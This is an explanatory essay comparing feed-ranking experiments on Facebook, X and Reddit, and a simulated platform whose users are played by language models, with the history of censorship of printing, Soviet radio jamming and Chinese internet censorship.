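The experiment's comparison group, who kept the ranked feed, also saw a temporarily stricter version of it than usual. Around the election, Meta made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's ranking, which it called "break-glass" measures. According to Tech Policy Press' *We Know a Little About Meta's Break Glass Measures*, they were meant to slow the spread of viral posts and strengthen moderation of inflammatory ones.

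In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) used another Meta dataset to track how often Facebook users saw articles from more than a thousand news sources. Untrustworthy sources' share of views fell by about 24% after the election and recovered after early March 2021. Guess and colleagues had reported that the ranked feed contained 40.9% less untrustworthy content than the chronological feed. If the emergency measures caused the whole 24% drop and applied throughout the experiment, the ordinary ranked feed would have contained only about 22% less than the chronological feed. The true figure could be well above 22%, because the measures covered only part of the experiment and the two teams defined "untrustworthy" differently.

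The original researchers replied that they had compared the chronological feed with the ranking in use at the time and had warned that a different ranking might produce different results. Courthouse News' *Researchers question claim about Facebook news algorithm curbing election misinformation* reports that Meta said it had been open about the measures. Michael Wagner, the study's independent observer, said the company had announced them publicly but the researchers had not discussed them much.

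The dispute mainly affects the claim that Facebook's ranking protects people from misinformation, though the finding on attitudes may also depend on the stricter feed. The drop that Bagchi and colleagues measured is also some of the better evidence that a platform's owner can, within days, change what hundreds of millions of people see. Meta then withdrew the measures, and some employees said it did so for growth.

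### Changing what the ranking favours

A chronological feed changes many things at once, some for the better and some for the worse, so the effects may cancel out. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024; published in *Science* in 2025) describes an experiment that changed one kind of content. The researchers did not need the platform's permission, because volunteers installed a browser extension that reordered their feed on X (formerly Twitter) before they saw it. A language model scored each political post for eight hostile or antidemocratic attitudes, such as support for partisan violence or opposition to cooperating with the other party. A post that expressed at least four of them counted as hostile.

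The experiment lasted ten days in the summer of 2024, three with ordinary feeds and seven with altered ones, and 1,256 people completed it. One group saw about 91% fewer hostile posts than its control group, and another saw 23% more than its own control group. Afterwards everyone rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 degrees (cold) to 100 (warm). Compared with their control groups, people who had seen fewer hostile posts were 2.1 degrees warmer, and those who had seen more were 2.5 degrees colder.

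The margins of error were wide, and the first effect could have been anywhere from 0.2 to 4.1 degrees. The result is more credible because the two halves of the experiment moved feelings in opposite directions by similar amounts, and because most participants said they hadn't noticed any effect on their experience. Use of the platform did not change significantly. But the final survey came the day after the experiment ended, so nobody knows how long the effects lasted. People who saw fewer hostile posts also felt less angry and sad while using the feed, and those who saw more felt angrier and sadder, but neither effect was significant in the final survey.

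A much longer experiment found a smaller effect. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five rankings on 9,386 users of Facebook, X and Reddit for six months from September 2024. One ranking promoted compassionate and well-reasoned posts and demoted insults and outrage. Another added news from 95 reliable outlets with varied politics. Taken together, the five reduced polarization by 0.027 standard deviations, and the gap between people's feelings about the two parties narrowed by about 1.5 degrees. That gap has widened by about 0.6 degrees a year in recent decades, so the reduction equals about two and a half years of widening.

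The gap narrowed partly because people felt less warmly towards their own party, which not everyone would count as progress. They also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms. Empathy for the other side and support for political violence did not change significantly. The researchers had planned to test ten outcomes and found significant effects on three, and the polarization result only just passed the usual threshold, so it could be partly luck. Piccardi and colleagues' similar finding makes that less likely.

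An effect of 0.027 standard deviations is about the smallest that the 2020 experiments could have detected, so the two teams' results are closer than their reports of "no effect" and success suggest.

Zuckerberg had refused fixes that would reduce engagement, but the effect on engagement in this experiment was small. People spent 0.37 fewer minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 fewer on Reddit, but 0.32 more on X. X's usual feed was apparently falling short even by its owners' own standard of time spent, at least on desktop computers, the only devices the extension could reach.

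### Switching ranking on

The 2020 experiments switched off Facebook's ranked feed for people who had used it, often for years. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) tested the effects of switching a ranked feed on as well as off. In 2023 X let its users choose between a ranked feed and a chronological one. Of the 4,965 Americans who completed the study, about three-quarters had been using the ranked feed. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one feed or the other and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks.

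Among people who started on the chronological feed, those who switched to the ranked one became more conservative on several current issues. For example, 25.2% of them thought the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who did not switch. On an index of all the questions about policy and current events, the difference was 0.12 standard deviations. Among people who started on the ranked feed, switching to the chronological one did not significantly change any of these opinions.

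The accounts people followed may explain this. The ranked feed contained more posts from political activists, and a larger share of conservative posts, than the chronological one. Some people who saw these posts started following the accounts behind them. Of those who switched ranking on, 11.7% followed at least one of the conservative accounts on the researchers' list, compared with 8.0% of those who didn't. A chronological feed shows posts from the accounts a user follows, so its share of conservative posts also rose, by 9 percentage points. Switching ranking off does not remove those accounts, and people who did so kept following the same kinds of accounts as before.

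This persistence weakens one common reading of the 2020 results, that ranking never affected people's attitudes because they stayed the same when it was turned off. If years of ranking had already shaped whom people followed, turning it off for three months would change little, however much it had influenced them earlier.

But Gauthier and colleagues found no effect on affective polarization in either direction. Their mechanism could explain why policy opinions don't change when a platform turns ranking off. It gives no reason to think that turning ranking on had made Facebook's users more polarized, and polarization was one of the main things the 2020 studies measured.

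Another difficulty is that people had chosen their own starting feed. Those on the chronological feed were slightly older, better educated and more interested in news, and they may have differed in ways that surveys don't measure, such as how much they like to be in control. The results held when the researchers adjusted for the differences they could measure. No one switched from chronological to ranked and back during the study, which would have tested directly whether the effects persist. The effects came mostly from Republicans and independents, and the study covered only one platform during one summer.

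It's also hard to say whether anyone intended the shift. Musk had owned the platform for more than six months, but he didn't endorse Trump until a year later. An earlier study had also found that Twitter's ranking favoured right-wing content before he bought it. A formula designed only to maximise engagement could have had the same effect.

### Simulated users

All these experiments changed the feed and left the rest of the platform as it was. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Can We Fix Social Media?*, argue that the trouble lies deeper than the feed, in how people share posts and choose whom to follow. They built a simulated platform with 500 users, each played by a language model with a personality based on a real respondent to an American election survey. At each step, one user could write a post about a news story, repost something or follow someone. After 10,000 steps, they looked at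 who followed whom.

They measured division with the *E–I index*, (E − I) / (E + I), where E is the number of ties between people of different parties and I is the number within the same party. It runs from −1, when all ties are within a party, to 1, when all are between parties. The average over five runs was −0.84, so about 92% of ties were within a party. A tenth of the users had 75 to 80% of the followers, and strongly partisan users had slightly more followers than moderate ones.

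The researchers then tried six reforms. Favouring empathetic and well-reasoned posts reduced division the most, but only moved the index to −0.74, with 87% of ties still within a party. It also concentrated attention on fewer users. A chronological feed spread attention much more evenly, reducing the most popular user's average follower count from 203 to 56. But it did not reduce division, and it strengthened the link between extreme views and popularity. Showing people more posts from the other party made little difference because they kept engaging with their own side. Hiding follower counts or users' biographies did not help much either.

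The basic version of the model used a simple kind of engagement ranking, although Larooij and Törnberg say that these problems arose without recommendation algorithms or engagement ranking. Each user saw ten posts at a time, and five of them were popular posts from people they did not follow. The four reforms that changed the feed altered only those five, so posts from followed accounts always filled the other half. The chronological version is a better test of the claim because it removed popularity from the selection. Its users still divided by party, so engagement ranking was not necessary for division in the model, though it clearly made attention more unequal.

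A more serious doubt is whether language models behave like people. A model asked to play a Republican or a Democrat may exaggerate the part, and real users follow people for many reasons besides politics. The researchers got similar patterns with two other language models, but those could share the same fault. The researchers call their results a starting point. Like Schelling's board, the simulation shows how a divided network could form without anyone planning it, but it doesn't establish how real ones formed.

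### One person's feed and everyone's

The three tests of steering give different answers for different changes.

| Change | Did it alter the outcome? | In the intended direction? | Did it last? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook's 2018 formula | Yes, for comments and probably for what parties posted | Yes for engagement; doubtful for well-being | The gain in engagement faded within about a year |
| Chronological feed, 2020 | Yes for content; not detectably for attitudes | Less incivility, but more untrustworthy content | Not tested after three months |
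| Fewer like-minded posts, 2020 | Yes for content; not detectably for attitudes | Only for content | Not tested after three months |
| Emergency measures, 2020 | Probably, for untrustworthy news | Yes | No, because Meta withdrew them |
| Fewer hostile posts on X, 2024 | Yes, by about 2 degrees | Yes | Not tested beyond the day after |
| Five new rankings, 2024–25 | Yes, by about 1.5 degrees | Yes for polarization; users' experience got worse | For up to six months, while the rankings ran |
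| Switching on X's ranking, 2023 | Yes for opinions on current issues; no for polarization | Unknown, since the owner's aim is unclear | Probably, through followed accounts |
| Six reforms in the simulation | Slightly for division; more for inequality of attention | Mixed | Not tested once a reform was removed |

Owners control what people see much more reliably than what people think. But the experiments on real users probably miss a large part of an owner's influence, because each one changed the feeds of only a few thousand people. A politician with a million followers has no reason to write differently for the few hundred in an experiment. If a platform changed the ranking for all of them, the politician would have a reason, as the Polish party did in 2018.

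Stray and colleagues expect this to work in favour of their rankings, because journalists and politicians would gain by being more constructive. That could happen, but journalists and politicians might instead learn to write posts that a classifier rates as compassionate while still attacking their opponents, much as publishers learned to get comments. An experiment on individual users can't show which would happen. A platform could try a new ranking in some countries and not in others, then compare what parties post. Facebook came close to doing this by accident. By September 2018 it was using a different mix, with more video, in 11 countries, but it hadn't chosen them at random, so even a careful comparison would have left some doubt about what caused any differences.

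## Attempts to control the printing press

The history of rulers' attempts to control printing is better evidence of how writers respond than the feed experiments are, because the rules applied to everyone, often for generations. However, it has no control group. Johannes Gutenberg was printing with movable type in Mainz by about 1450, and within a century most rulers in Western Europe were trying to control what printers sold. Some relied on *prior licensing*, which barred anyone from publishing a work without official permission. Others let books appear and then banned the ones they disliked. The Catholic Church, England and France each used both methods but relied on different people to enforce them.

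### How the Catholic Index worked

The Church wanted above all to keep Protestant ideas away from Catholics. Ada Palmer, a historian at the University of Chicago, says in Greenberg's podcast interview *Content moderation and its dis-content-moderators* (2022) that inquisitors thought a reader could go to hell forever for being slightly wrong about theology. So they worried more about John Calvin, whose books appealed to pious people, than about atheists, whom they considered already lost.

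The University of Paris issued the first formal list of forbidden books in 1544. Pope Paul IV issued the first Roman *Index of Prohibited Books* in 1559, condemning about 1,000 writings. *Freedom of the Press?* (Becker, Pino and Vidal-Robert, 2021) reports that more than half of these contained nothing against religion but were by authors who had left the Catholic faith. Printers and booksellers objected strongly. The Council of Trent, an assembly of bishops that met to answer the Reformation, admitted that despite many earlier bans "no salutary remedy has availed" (translation from Bridwell Library's *The Council of Trent*). A revised Index followed in 1564. It gave no reasons for its bans, which covered everything by 610 authors, particular works by 69 more, and 297 anonymous titles (Bridwell Library, *Index Librorum Prohibitorum*).

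The new list came with ten rules, which the Internet Modern History Sourcebook's *Council of Trent* reprints. In Rome, the pope's vicar and his official theologian, the Master of the Sacred Palace, had to examine every book before anyone printed it. Elsewhere, the local inquisitor examined books with the bishop or an expert the bishop chose. Examiners could not charge a fee, and their approval had to appear at the front of the book. Inspectors visited print shops and bookshops, and booksellers had to keep an approved list of their stock. Travellers had to report any books they brought into a city, and heirs had to submit inherited books before using them. Penalties ranged from confiscation to excommunication.

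According to Catholic Online, officials in Rome used to examine a book only after somebody complained about it. They did not try to read everything printed abroad. *Forbidden Knowledge* (Marcus, 2020) describes three bodies that shared the work: the Master of the Sacred Palace, the Roman Inquisition and, from 1572, a committee called the Congregation of the Index. Priests read the lists of banned books aloud from pulpits and nailed them to cathedral doors.

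Many condemned books were too useful to lose. If a book was mostly sound, theologians could specify passages for owners or censors to ink out or cut from each copy, a practice called expurgation. Italian physicians spent decades persuading the Church to let them have expurgated copies of medical works by Protestants such as Leonhart Fuchs. In 1670 the physician Francesco Redi, who had a licence from the Inquisition to own many forbidden books, joked to his patron that such books would cost him his soul. Marcus argues that the Index suppressed some texts while giving doctors and churchmen an organized way to discuss others. This privilege went to educated men, and the system kept those books from most of the population.

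Enforcement varied widely. Marcus cites an account of Venetian booksellers who hid banned books under their benches or tipped them into a canal when an inquisitor approached. France and most of Germany did not accept the 1564 Index, and Spain's Inquisition issued its own lists.

### What happened to banned authors

Becker and colleagues tested whether printers obeyed the bans. They matched 2,118 banned authors to a catalogue of about 710,000 editions from 1452 to 1650. For each list of banned authors, they took the cities within 500 kilometres of where it was issued and counted how often printers there published each author in the decades before and after its issue. They compared the change for newly banned authors with the change for authors not on the list. A war or a paper shortage that reduced all printing would affect both groups alike, so it would not distort the comparison.

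Before the Paris list of 1544, a given city had a 2.3% chance of printing a given banned author in a decade. The list lowered this by about 1.5 percentage points, or roughly two-thirds. The Venetian list of 1549 had a similar effect. Bans seemed to work better near the city that issued them, though the difference was usually too small to be certain. The lists had little effect in Spain and Portugal. Becker and colleagues suggest that this was because, in Spain, the Inquisition had been prosecuting printers and authors for decades before it published a list.

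From 1559 onwards, the lists of banned authors no longer reduced the printing of Protestant reformers' works. There was hardly any left to reduce near Rome. There was still plenty around Munich, but the list of 1582 had no measurable effect on it. The lists issued in Rome and Parma still reduced the printing of other banned authors, many of them critics within the Church.

The study treats every work by a listed author as banned, although about a third of them had only some of their works condemned. A more serious problem is that the catalogue contains only known books. If officials destroyed an edition, or a printer hid the author's name, it may be missing from the catalogue, which would make the ban look more effective than it was.

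*The unintended consequences of censorship* (Becker, Pino and Vidal Robert, 2022), a summary for general readers by the same economists, concludes that the Church "succeeded in its primary aim of quelling dissenting ideas". This goes further than their evidence, which is about printing, and much of northern Europe stayed Protestant. They also found that German cities that printed more banned authors attracted more famous people, but only if the cities were Catholic. The censors may have driven talented people away, but tolerant cities could also have attracted both scholars and daring printers for other reasons.

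### The effect on Italian scholars

Blasutto and de la Croix (2023), in *Catholic Censorship and the Demise of Knowledge Production in Early Modern Italy*, studied scholars' output under the Index. They listed nearly 3,000 published members of Italian universities and academies between 1400 and 1750, and counted each one's publications in today's library catalogues, including later editions. The median fell from 93 publications for Italian scholars of 1470–1539 to 27 for those of 1680–1749, while the British median rose from 77 to 137.

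The Church censored the best-known scholars most. Among those active in 1470–1539, the median censored author had roughly 1,200 publications, about thirteen times the median for all scholars. By 1680–1749, the ratio had fallen to about six, and the share of scholars with a censored work from 11% to 5%. The Church might have become more lenient, or the ablest people might have moved to safer subjects. Michelangelo Ricci, a Roman mathematician born in 1619, gave up mathematics and became an authority on church law.

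To estimate what would have happened without censorship, Blasutto and de la Croix built a model with two kinds of book, compliant and revolutionary. Each generation of authors learns from the books it can find, so the more common kind tends to improve faster, which leads more printers to choose it. This feedback creates a tipping point. If the Church removes a share β of revolutionary books, they take over in the long run only if they start with more than 1/(2 − β) of the market. That threshold is 50% without censorship and about 55% at the estimated censorship rate of 18%. In the model, the revolutionary share was 52% just before the Index, so this rate of censorship was enough to reverse the trend. The share fell to 29% by 1680–1749, whereas without censorship the model has it rising to 62%.

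Blasutto and de la Croix conclude that without censorship the average logarithm of publications per scholar would have been 43% higher in that last period. Because the measure is logarithmic, this increase, from 4.2 to 6.0 in the model, means about six times as many publications for a typical scholar. About half of the loss came from the move towards permitted subjects and the rest from the missing books themselves. The decline in Italian incomes had only about a quarter as much effect.

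These figures are only as reliable as the model, because there was no uncensored Italy to compare them with. Other reasonable assumptions gave results from 27% to 59%. The estimated starting point is so close to the threshold that a small error in it could greatly change the long-run outcome. As a check, Blasutto and de la Croix applied the model to Great Britain with censorship set to zero, and it matched the British figures fairly well. But English printers needed official permission for most of the period before 1695.

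### The Stationers' bargain

In England the state left much of the policing of the press to the Stationers' Company, the guild of London's printers, bookbinders and booksellers. In 1557 Mary I, a Catholic, gave it a charter that limited printing to its members and a few people with royal patents. Its officers could search the premises of any printer or bookseller in the kingdom, seize illegal books and imprison people who resisted. Mary's Protestant half-sister Elizabeth confirmed the charter two years later, since the company could enforce either religion.

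A member who entered a title in the company's register gained the sole right to print it. The company therefore had its own reason to look for secret presses, which might be pirating a member's almanac or schoolbook. Its searches could also turn up pamphlets against the bishops, at very little cost to the Crown. But the searchers cared most about piracy, and had less reason to pursue a fellow member who was making good money from sedition.

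The system could stop a determined group from printing. In 1588 and 1589 a secret press that moved from house to house printed satires on the bishops under the name Martin Marprelate. Officials captured the press near Manchester, and only one more tract appeared after that. But Puritan opposition to the bishops continued for decades.

On 11 July 1637 the Star Chamber, a royal court that sat without a jury, tightened the rules on printing. It allowed twenty master printers, besides the king's and the universities' own, and made each put up a bond of £300. Even old books needed a new licence to be reprinted. Anyone who ran an illegal press faced the pillory and a whipping. Parliament, in conflict with Charles I, abolished the court in July 1641, and no other body could enforce its decree. About 850 titles survive from 1640 and about 4,000 from 1642. Most of the new ones were short, and the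 approach of civil war gave people much to argue about, so the end of licensing explains only part of the increase.

Anyone could now pirate the Stationers' books, so the company petitioned Parliament for new controls. Palmer tells Greenberg that the company exploited fear of Catholic pamphlets to get a paid role in censorship. In June 1643 Parliament, which wanted to silence its own critics, restored licensing and the company's powers of search.

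### Milton, Locke and the end of licensing

The poet John Milton answered in November 1644 with *Areopagitica*, a pamphlet he published without a licence. He wrote that licensing came from the Inquisition, and recalled meeting Galileo, then its prisoner, in Italy. He argued that licensing would fail anyway, because bad ideas also spread by word of mouth and the job of licenser was so tedious that only ignorant or greedy people would want it. He also thought readers benefited from being exposed to error, since truth would win "in a free and open encounter".

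Milton opposed requiring permission before a book was printed, but he accepted that the authorities could burn a harmful book once it was out, and he would not have tolerated Catholic books. Parliament took little notice of his argument. By 1651 he was working for the new republic and licensing its official newspaper.

After the monarchy returned, the Licensing Act of 1662 revived most of the 1637 system. Under the act, judges approved law books and bishops approved theology. Charles II put Roger L'Estrange in charge of searching for illegal presses. In 1663, L'Estrange raided the printer John Twyn before dawn and found him at work on a book that justified killing kings, and Twyn was hanged. L'Estrange complained that the Stationers could not police a trade they profited from.

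The Act was temporary, so Parliament had to keep renewing it. In 1695 the House of Lords wanted to renew it again, but the Commons refused. The Commons' objections drew on a memorandum by John Locke, the philosopher who had opposed a lower cap on interest. The Commons complained that the Act gave the Stationers a monopoly, which made books expensive and badly printed. The Act also allowed officers to search houses on suspicion, and banned "offensive" books without defining the word. Importers could land foreign books only in London, where stock might spoil while they waited for an inspector.

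Locke had also written that people should be free to print whatever they could lawfully say, and answer for it afterwards, but the Commons left that principle out. Many members expected to pass a better licensing law, but several later bills failed, partly because Whigs and Tories each feared a licenser from the other party. Parliament ended prior licensing largely because it disliked a trade monopoly and could not agree on a replacement.

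The government still punished people after publication. It put Daniel Defoe in the pillory in 1703 for a satire on the Church party, and hanged a young printer, John Matthews, in 1719 for a pamphlet supporting the exiled Stuarts. But London had a daily newspaper by 1702, and printers set up in many provincial towns where the old law had forbidden them to work. The Stationers kept asking for protection. In 1710 Parliament gave authors, or the publishers who bought their rights, a copyright of 14 years, renewable once if the author was still alive. This let the company protect its income without policing the press for the state.

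### Censors and smugglers in France

France had a far more elaborate system of control. An author or publisher who wanted to print a book legally applied for a royal privilege, which combined official permission with the sole right to sell the book. A censor read the manuscript and often commented on its style as well as its opinions, because a privilege was also a royal endorsement. By 1789 the Crown had nearly 180 censors, most of them unpaid. It also limited Paris to 36 printing houses, which were easy to inspect and had good reason to protect their position.

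Official approval implied the king's endorsement, and many books were too bold for him to recommend but hardly worth suppressing. If French printers couldn't produce them, Dutch and Swiss printers would. Guillaume-Chrétien de Lamoignon de Malesherbes, who directed the book trade from 1750 to 1763, therefore often granted *tacit permissions*. An official recorded the title, often as if it were an imported book, and the police left the book alone. The title page might say "Amsterdam" or "London" even if the printer worked in Paris. Malesherbes later wrote that someone who read only the books with full official approval would be almost a century behind everyone else.

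The *Encyclopédie*, a vast reference work edited by Denis Diderot and Jean d'Alembert, tested this system. It began in 1751 with a royal privilege. In 1758 a censor carelessly approved *De l'esprit*, a book by Claude-Adrien Helvétius that traced morality to pleasure and pain. The resulting scandal led the Crown to withdraw the *Encyclopédie*'s privilege in 1759, after seven volumes. But thousands of subscribers had paid in advance, and the work employed many craftsmen. Diderot finished the remaining text in Paris, and his publishers distributed it from 1765 under a false Swiss address. Officials knowingly let them. Diderot's daughter recalled that when Malesherbes had earlier ordered a search for her father's papers, he warned Diderot in advance and hid the papers in his own house.

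Authors who could not get permission to print their books had them printed abroad. The American historian Robert Darnton spent decades reading the archives of the Société typographique de Neuchâtel, a Swiss publisher that sold to French booksellers from 1769 to 1789. Its agents hired porters to carry packs of unbound sheets over the Jura mountains at night. Some smugglers insured shipments for a percentage of their value and paid the owner if customs officers seized them. Others hid the sheets of a banned book between those of a legal one and bribed the inspectors.

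Booksellers used "philosophical books" in their letters to mean any forbidden books, including pornography and scandal about the royal family. Darnton counted 720 such titles in circulation. One of the most popular was Baron d'Holbach's atheist *System of Nature*, which the Paris high court had ordered burned in 1770. Simon Burrows and Mark Curran later entered the Swiss firm's business records in a database and argued that a single foreign publisher was a poor guide to what the French as a whole were reading. That objection weakens Darnton's ranking of best-sellers much more than his evidence of how smuggling worked.

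The border was not always so easy to cross. In June 1783 the foreign minister, the comte de Vergennes, ordered that all imported books go to Paris for inspection, wherever their buyers lived. A crate going from Geneva to Lyon now had to detour hundreds of kilometres. Darnton found that the order damaged the Swiss firm's French trade more than years of bans on particular titles had. It hurt the trade in legal books as much as illegal ones, and provincial booksellers protested loudly.

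### Books that nobody wrote

Counts of banned editions leave out books that authors were too frightened to write or print. In *Tools for Thinking About Censorship* (Reactor, 2024), Palmer argues that most censorship is self-censorship, and that authorities deliberately cultivate most of this self-censorship. She reasons that scaring thousands of people with one public trial costs far less than searching all their homes.

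Her main example is Galileo, whom the Inquisition condemned in 1633 for defending the view that the Earth goes round the Sun. The trial made him more famous. But René Descartes, then living in the Dutch Republic, had almost finished *The World*, which also described a moving Earth. When he heard about the condemnation, he held the book back, and it did not appear until 1664, fourteen years after his death. In his *Principles of Philosophy* (1644), he defined motion in a way that let him deny that the Earth moves.

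The judges at the trial may well have wanted to frighten astronomers in general, but nothing in the record suggests that they had Descartes in mind. Palmer goes too far when she writes that the purpose of the trial was to scare him.

The way the inquisitors used their time is better evidence for Palmer's view. They complained constantly of having too few staff, yet they spent hours inking out passages in books they could have burned in seconds. Conrad Gessner's encyclopedia of animals thanked the "learned and excellent" scholars who had sent him pictures. If a scholar was Protestant, Catholic owners had to cross out the compliment, but they could keep the picture and the name. Palmer told Jillian York of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, that such marks reminded readers on page after page that somebody was watching. Marcus explains expurgation more practically, as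 the compromise that let physicians keep their books. Both could be right, since a doctor who crossed out praise of Protestants could still use the book's medical content and would see the marks whenever he read it.

Diderot spent over three months in prison in 1749 for a book that questioned the existence of God, and afterwards left much of his boldest work unpublished. Palmer told York that Diderot did this to protect the *Encyclopédie*. He never published *Rameau's Nephew*, and the only copy in his handwriting turned up on a Paris bookstall around 1890.

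These cases show that fear changed what important writers published, but they cannot show that this accounted for most censorship, because nobody can count unwritten books. Blasutto and de la Croix estimate that half of Italy's loss came from a shift to permitted subjects, but this doesn't measure the effect of fear, which their main model leaves out. In the model, printers move to compliant books because censorship has left the next generation with fewer good noncompliant books to learn from. A regime could therefore change what people write even without frightening them.

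### Did control of print fail?

Palmer points out in UChicago News' *Historian Ada Palmer traces censorship of radical ideas across centuries* that whether censorship worked depends on what the censors wanted. People often say instead that rulers simply failed to control the press, and Barnett and colleagues use the Catholic case to argue that nobody can hold back a powerful technology. The ratings below are judgements, and "revenue" means income for the regime's own printers and booksellers.

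| Regime | Stopping a book | Stopping a movement | Changing what people wrote | Keeping revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catholic Index | Partly: fewer local editions, but copies survived | Yes in Italy and Spain, with help from the Inquisition; no in northern Europe | Yes, probably a great deal | Poor: some printers lost business or closed |
| English licensing, 1557–1695 | Partly until 1641; less reliably after 1662 | No | Somewhat | Good for the Stationers, except in the early 1640s |
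| French privileges and permissions | Seldom for long | No | Yes: authors hid their names or held work back | Mixed: Paris printers kept their monopoly, but foreign firms took many sales |

The common claim is most accurate about individual books, which could survive even a successful raid. Palmer told York about a Portuguese book attacking Jesuit schooling, printed in Naples in the 1740s. Officials seized the whole shipment in Lisbon harbour and destroyed it. Within three months, one of the inquisitors responsible had secretly printed a new edition from a copy he had kept.

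The evidence on whether censorship stopped movements is mixed. The small Protestant groups in Italy and Spain in the 1540s and 1550s were almost gone a generation later, though arrests and executions probably did more to destroy them than lists of banned books. In Germany and England, princes or Parliament protected the people whom censors wanted to silence, and printers could find a safe town. In France, it is hard to say how much forbidden books contributed to the Revolution. Darnton thinks they weakened respect for the monarchy, while the historian Roger Chartier doubts that readers believed everything they enjoyed reading.

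Censors were more successful at changing what people wrote, though the evidence for this is the least direct. Smugglers could help only after an author had decided what to risk writing.

The aims also conflicted. Strict bans sent customers to foreign printers, so Malesherbes preferred to let bold books appear quietly in Paris. The English Crown got cheap enforcement by protecting the Stationers' profits, but resentment of those profits helped end licensing. Officials in Rome had less reason to compromise, because the cost of their bans fell mostly on booksellers in cities such as Venice.

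## State control of broadcasting and the internet

Radio transmitters are harder to hide than printing presses, because anyone with a direction finder can locate one while it is on. Governments also had a good reason to license broadcasters, because two nearby stations on the same frequency drown each other out. In 1926 an American court ruled that the commerce secretary could not choose stations' frequencies, and nearly 200 new stations went on the air within months. The interference was so bad that in 1927 Congress required every station to have a licence. Britain gave the BBC a monopoly. Because there were so few transmitters, a government that wanted to control what people heard had to deal with only a few managers.

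### Soviet jamming

Foreign stations were harder to control. Short-wave signals bounce off the upper atmosphere, so a transmitter in West Germany could reach listeners deep inside the Soviet Union. From 1948 Soviet engineers jammed many Western programmes by broadcasting noise on the same frequencies. According to a September 1986 memo to the Soviet leadership, local jammers in 81 cities had a range of up to about 30 kilometres, and long-distance jammers covered about 30% of the country. Many city residents waited to listen until they were at their country cottages.

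R. Eugene Parta, who ran audience research for the American-funded station Radio Liberty, drew on interviews with more than 50,000 Soviet citizens travelling abroad. He estimated that about a quarter of Soviet adults heard a Western station in a typical week in the 1980s. The people the state allowed to travel were hardly representative of the population, and Parta could only partly correct for this. Jamming did reduce audiences, though. Radio Liberty gained many listeners after the Soviet Union stopped jamming it in November 1988.

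### Fear, friction and flooding

Every internet user can transmit. In March 2000 President Clinton said China's efforts to control the internet were like trying to nail Jell-O to the wall. The political scientist Margaret Roberts noted in *Fear, Friction, and Flooding* (2014) that many scholars also expected censorship to fail in the information age.

*Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission* (Roberts, 2017) uses those three words to explain how China censors. Fear is the threat of punishment. China's speech laws are vague enough to apply to almost anyone, but officials mostly use them against journalists, activists and people with large online followings. As with the Index, nobody can count what these people decide not to write.

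Friction makes information take more time or money to get. The best-known example is China's Great Firewall, which blocks chosen foreign websites. Users can get round it with a virtual private network (VPN), which routes their traffic through a computer abroad, but they have to find one, set it up and often pay for it. Companies also delete posts and block keywords on the government's orders.

Flooding means burying unwelcome news under other material. Roberts and two colleagues estimated that government workers write about 448 million social media posts a year under false names, mostly cheering for the government and often timed for a crisis.

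Roberts compares friction to a tax, which most people avoid by consuming something else. Surveys found that only 3 to 5% of urban residents used a VPN and only half of urban internet users knew the Great Firewall existed. Many people who knew about VPNs but didn't use one said they had no reason to, didn't know how or found it too much trouble. Very few mentioned fear. VPN users were richer, younger, better educated and more interested in politics. China therefore leaves its best-informed citizens a way around the firewall, much as the Church let physicians keep expurgated books.

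### Which posts the censors deleted

Companies that run Chinese websites do much of the censoring themselves. The government can fine or close a company that leaves forbidden posts up, so some have employed as many as 1,000 censors. The English Crown used the Stationers' Company in a similar way, although it offered the company a monopoly as well as threatening it.

In *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression*, King, Pan and Roberts (2013) studied what Chinese censors removed. They built a system that downloaded posts from 1,382 Chinese sites before the censors could read them and later checked whether each post was still there. They collected about 3.7 million posts on 85 topics from the first half of 2011 and analysed a random sample of 127,283. The censors had deleted about 13%, usually within a day.

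The researchers matched each of 87 bursts of online discussion to an event, then subtracted the share of posts deleted at other times from the share deleted during the burst. The difference averaged 27 percentage points for events that might bring crowds together, such as protests, compared with −1 point for government policies and −4 points for other news.

Whether a post attacked or supported the government made no measurable difference to whether China's censors deleted it. They deleted about 80% of both kinds of post about three events with the potential for protest, including unrest in Inner Mongolia, and about 10% of both kinds about three policy topics. They left up a post that called the one-child policy brutal, but deleted one that condemned a man who had set off bombs in the city of Fuzhou and praised the government's housing policy. They also deleted most posts about a rumour that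 salt protected people against radiation from Japan, which had led people to rush to the shops to buy it. Criticism of the censors was an exception, and they consistently removed a lot of it.

King and colleagues conclude that the Chinese government cares more about stopping people from organizing than about stopping complaints. Complaints can even show leaders which local officials are doing badly. But the researchers could not observe posts that keyword filters blocked or that people were too afraid to write, and they left out short-message services like Weibo, China's equivalent of Twitter. *Dilemma of Criticism* cites other research arguing that the party tends to ban news that directly threatens its legitimacy. King and colleagues' data also come from 2011, before Xi Jinping became leader and tightened the censorship laws, so critics may well have less freedom now.

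### Free access for students in Beijing

If friction works mainly by putting people off, removing it should lead them to read what the government blocks. *The Impact of Media Censorship* (Chen and Yang, 2018) tested this on students at two universities in Beijing. The researchers recruited about 1,800 students, set aside 331 who already used tools to get around censorship, and gave a random selection of the others 18 months' free access to the whole internet, starting in December 2015. The service normally cost $25 a month and took less than a minute to set up.

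Only 55% of the students who received uncensored internet access and nothing else activated it. By comparison, 86% of students who won a free account with a Chinese video service activated it within a week. Among the students who actively used the uncensored connection, fewer than 5% regularly read foreign news.

Chen and Yang also encouraged some of the students to read foreign news. Two months of newsletters about foreign news sites had little effect. For the next two months, they paid students $2.50 for each correct answer to quizzes based on the front page of the *New York Times*' Chinese edition. This got students reading, and many continued after the payments stopped. About 23% of this group later paid to renew their access. Some of them probably wanted Google or entertainment more than news, since nearly 21% of the students who had received no encouragement also intended to renew.

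Students who read the foreign news became more pessimistic about China's economy, more sceptical of the government and more likely to plan to study abroad, but not more likely to protest. They passed on little of what they learned. If a student who read foreign news knew about a sensitive event, a roommate was only about 13 percentage points more likely to know about it. Chen and Yang calculated that the information would not spread through the student population even if many more students had access, but would if all of them also received the encouragement.

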